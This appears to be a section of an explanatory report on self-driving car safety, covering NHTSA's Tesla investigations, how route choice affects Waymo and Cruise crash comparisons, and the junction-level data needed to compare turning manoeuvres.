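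NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to include what the system detected, whether the detection was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and which lane the system planned to use. The timeline could show whether a car misidentified the lane markings or identified them correctly but planned to use the wrong lane.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla was slow to gather evidence. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). In March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for answers about tests and software changes to April 13. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), from October or later, lists the opening of the investigation but no upgrade or closure.

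A separate investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, advanced to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA lists nine crashes in that case, one of them fatal. Those crashes concern what the cameras can detect, so they should not count as evidence about turns.

Another fatal crash did involve a junction rule. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 with driver assistance on ran a stop sign in New Jersey, killing an 82-year-old. Tesla's own data confirm that the system was engaged. One crash is not enough to estimate how often such failures happen.

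### Turns avoided and near misses

A crash rate per mile depends partly on the route. Suppose human drivers and robotaxis both crash once in every 500,000 unprotected left turns. If human drivers make one such turn per mile and robotaxis make one every two miles, the robotaxis will have half as many of these crashes per mile, even though they are no safer at each turn.

Waymo's adjustment of the human crash rate does not account for how many turns its cars make, but route choice is unlikely to explain its junction result. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers at each junction manoeuvre, they would have to make about one twenty-seventh as many equally risky manoeuvres per mile to have 15 crashes instead of 404. Route choice could have a much larger effect on a comparison of left turns alone. For example, while Cruise had unprotected left turns switched off, its cars added miles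 to their record without making the manoeuvre that had led to the crash.

Crash records also reflect the performance of the whole car, not just its learned driving policy. Maps, hand-written rules and emergency braking may prevent a crash after the policy makes a mistake, or cause one after it chooses a safe action. Cruise did not specify in its reports whether the reflexive planner was learned or written by hand. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore good evidence that the complete system is safe where it operates, but weaker evidence that a learned policy can generalise without those other components.

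That evidence also comes from limited conditions. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that robotaxi data mostly reflect controlled environments and mild weather. Heavy snow, for example, could hide the lane markings that a car needs to find its exit.

Collision counts also leave out near misses, such as when a robotaxi pulls out too early and an oncoming driver brakes in time. Sudden braking can also injure people without a crash. A TechCrunch investigation, as reported by Engadget, found dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. These injuries happened during testing, so they do not show how common hard braking is in passenger service.

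### Left-hand traffic as a test of transfer

All five areas in Waymo's comparison are in the United States, where traffic keeps to the right. Driving in London or Tokyo, where cars turn right across oncoming traffic, would test whether the system's skill at turns carries over. It could carry over if the policy has learned to yield whenever its path crosses that of oncoming cars. A policy that has learned to wait only after the command "left" would hesitate at left turns, which are easier there, and might pull out too early when turning right.

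Engineers could prepare a policy for left-hand traffic by mirroring recordings from the United States, so that every left turn becomes a right turn. Mirroring alone would not be enough, because it reverses the text on signs and local rules differ. For example, many US junctions allow a right turn on red, but Britain has no general rule allowing a left turn on red.

A fair test would compare right turns in London with left turns in a US city, and straight crossings in both. If performance fell equally on turns and crossings, unfamiliar streets or drivers would be a likely cause. A much larger fall on turns across oncoming traffic would suggest that the change of side was the cause. In the earlier nuPlan result, a planner trained in Las Vegas scored lowest in Singapore, but these causes cannot be separated because both the city and the side of the road changed.

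### Data for a comparison by manoeuvre

To compare manoeuvres properly, companies would need to publish the following for left turns, right turns and straight crossings:

- the number of times their cars made each manoeuvre, with protected and unprotected turns counted separately
- the number of crashes, with what each vehicle was doing and which one had to yield
- the number of near misses under a fixed definition, such as two vehicles passing through the same point less than a second apart
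- the number of times a human driver took over, if the car had one
- the number of times the route planner avoided the manoeuvre
- the type of junction, the traffic and the software version

Researchers would need matching figures for human drivers at the same junctions. They could count turns and near misses from roadside camera footage and get crash counts from police records. The crash data would have to cover many junctions, because serious collisions are rare at any single one.

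Waymo has probably driven far enough to compare its left turns with those of human drivers. If its cars made one unprotected left turn every ten miles, its 271.3 million miles would include about 27 million of them. If human drivers had one injury crash per million such turns, three million turns without an injury crash would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower.

Ranking Waymo's own manoeuvres would be harder, because it has had so few junction crashes. If the 15 injury crashes were divided equally, each manoeuvre would have five, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 11.7, so only a very large difference between manoeuvres would be detectable. Near misses are more frequent, so counting them could narrow these intervals, but researchers would first have to check that manoeuvres with more near misses also have more crashes.
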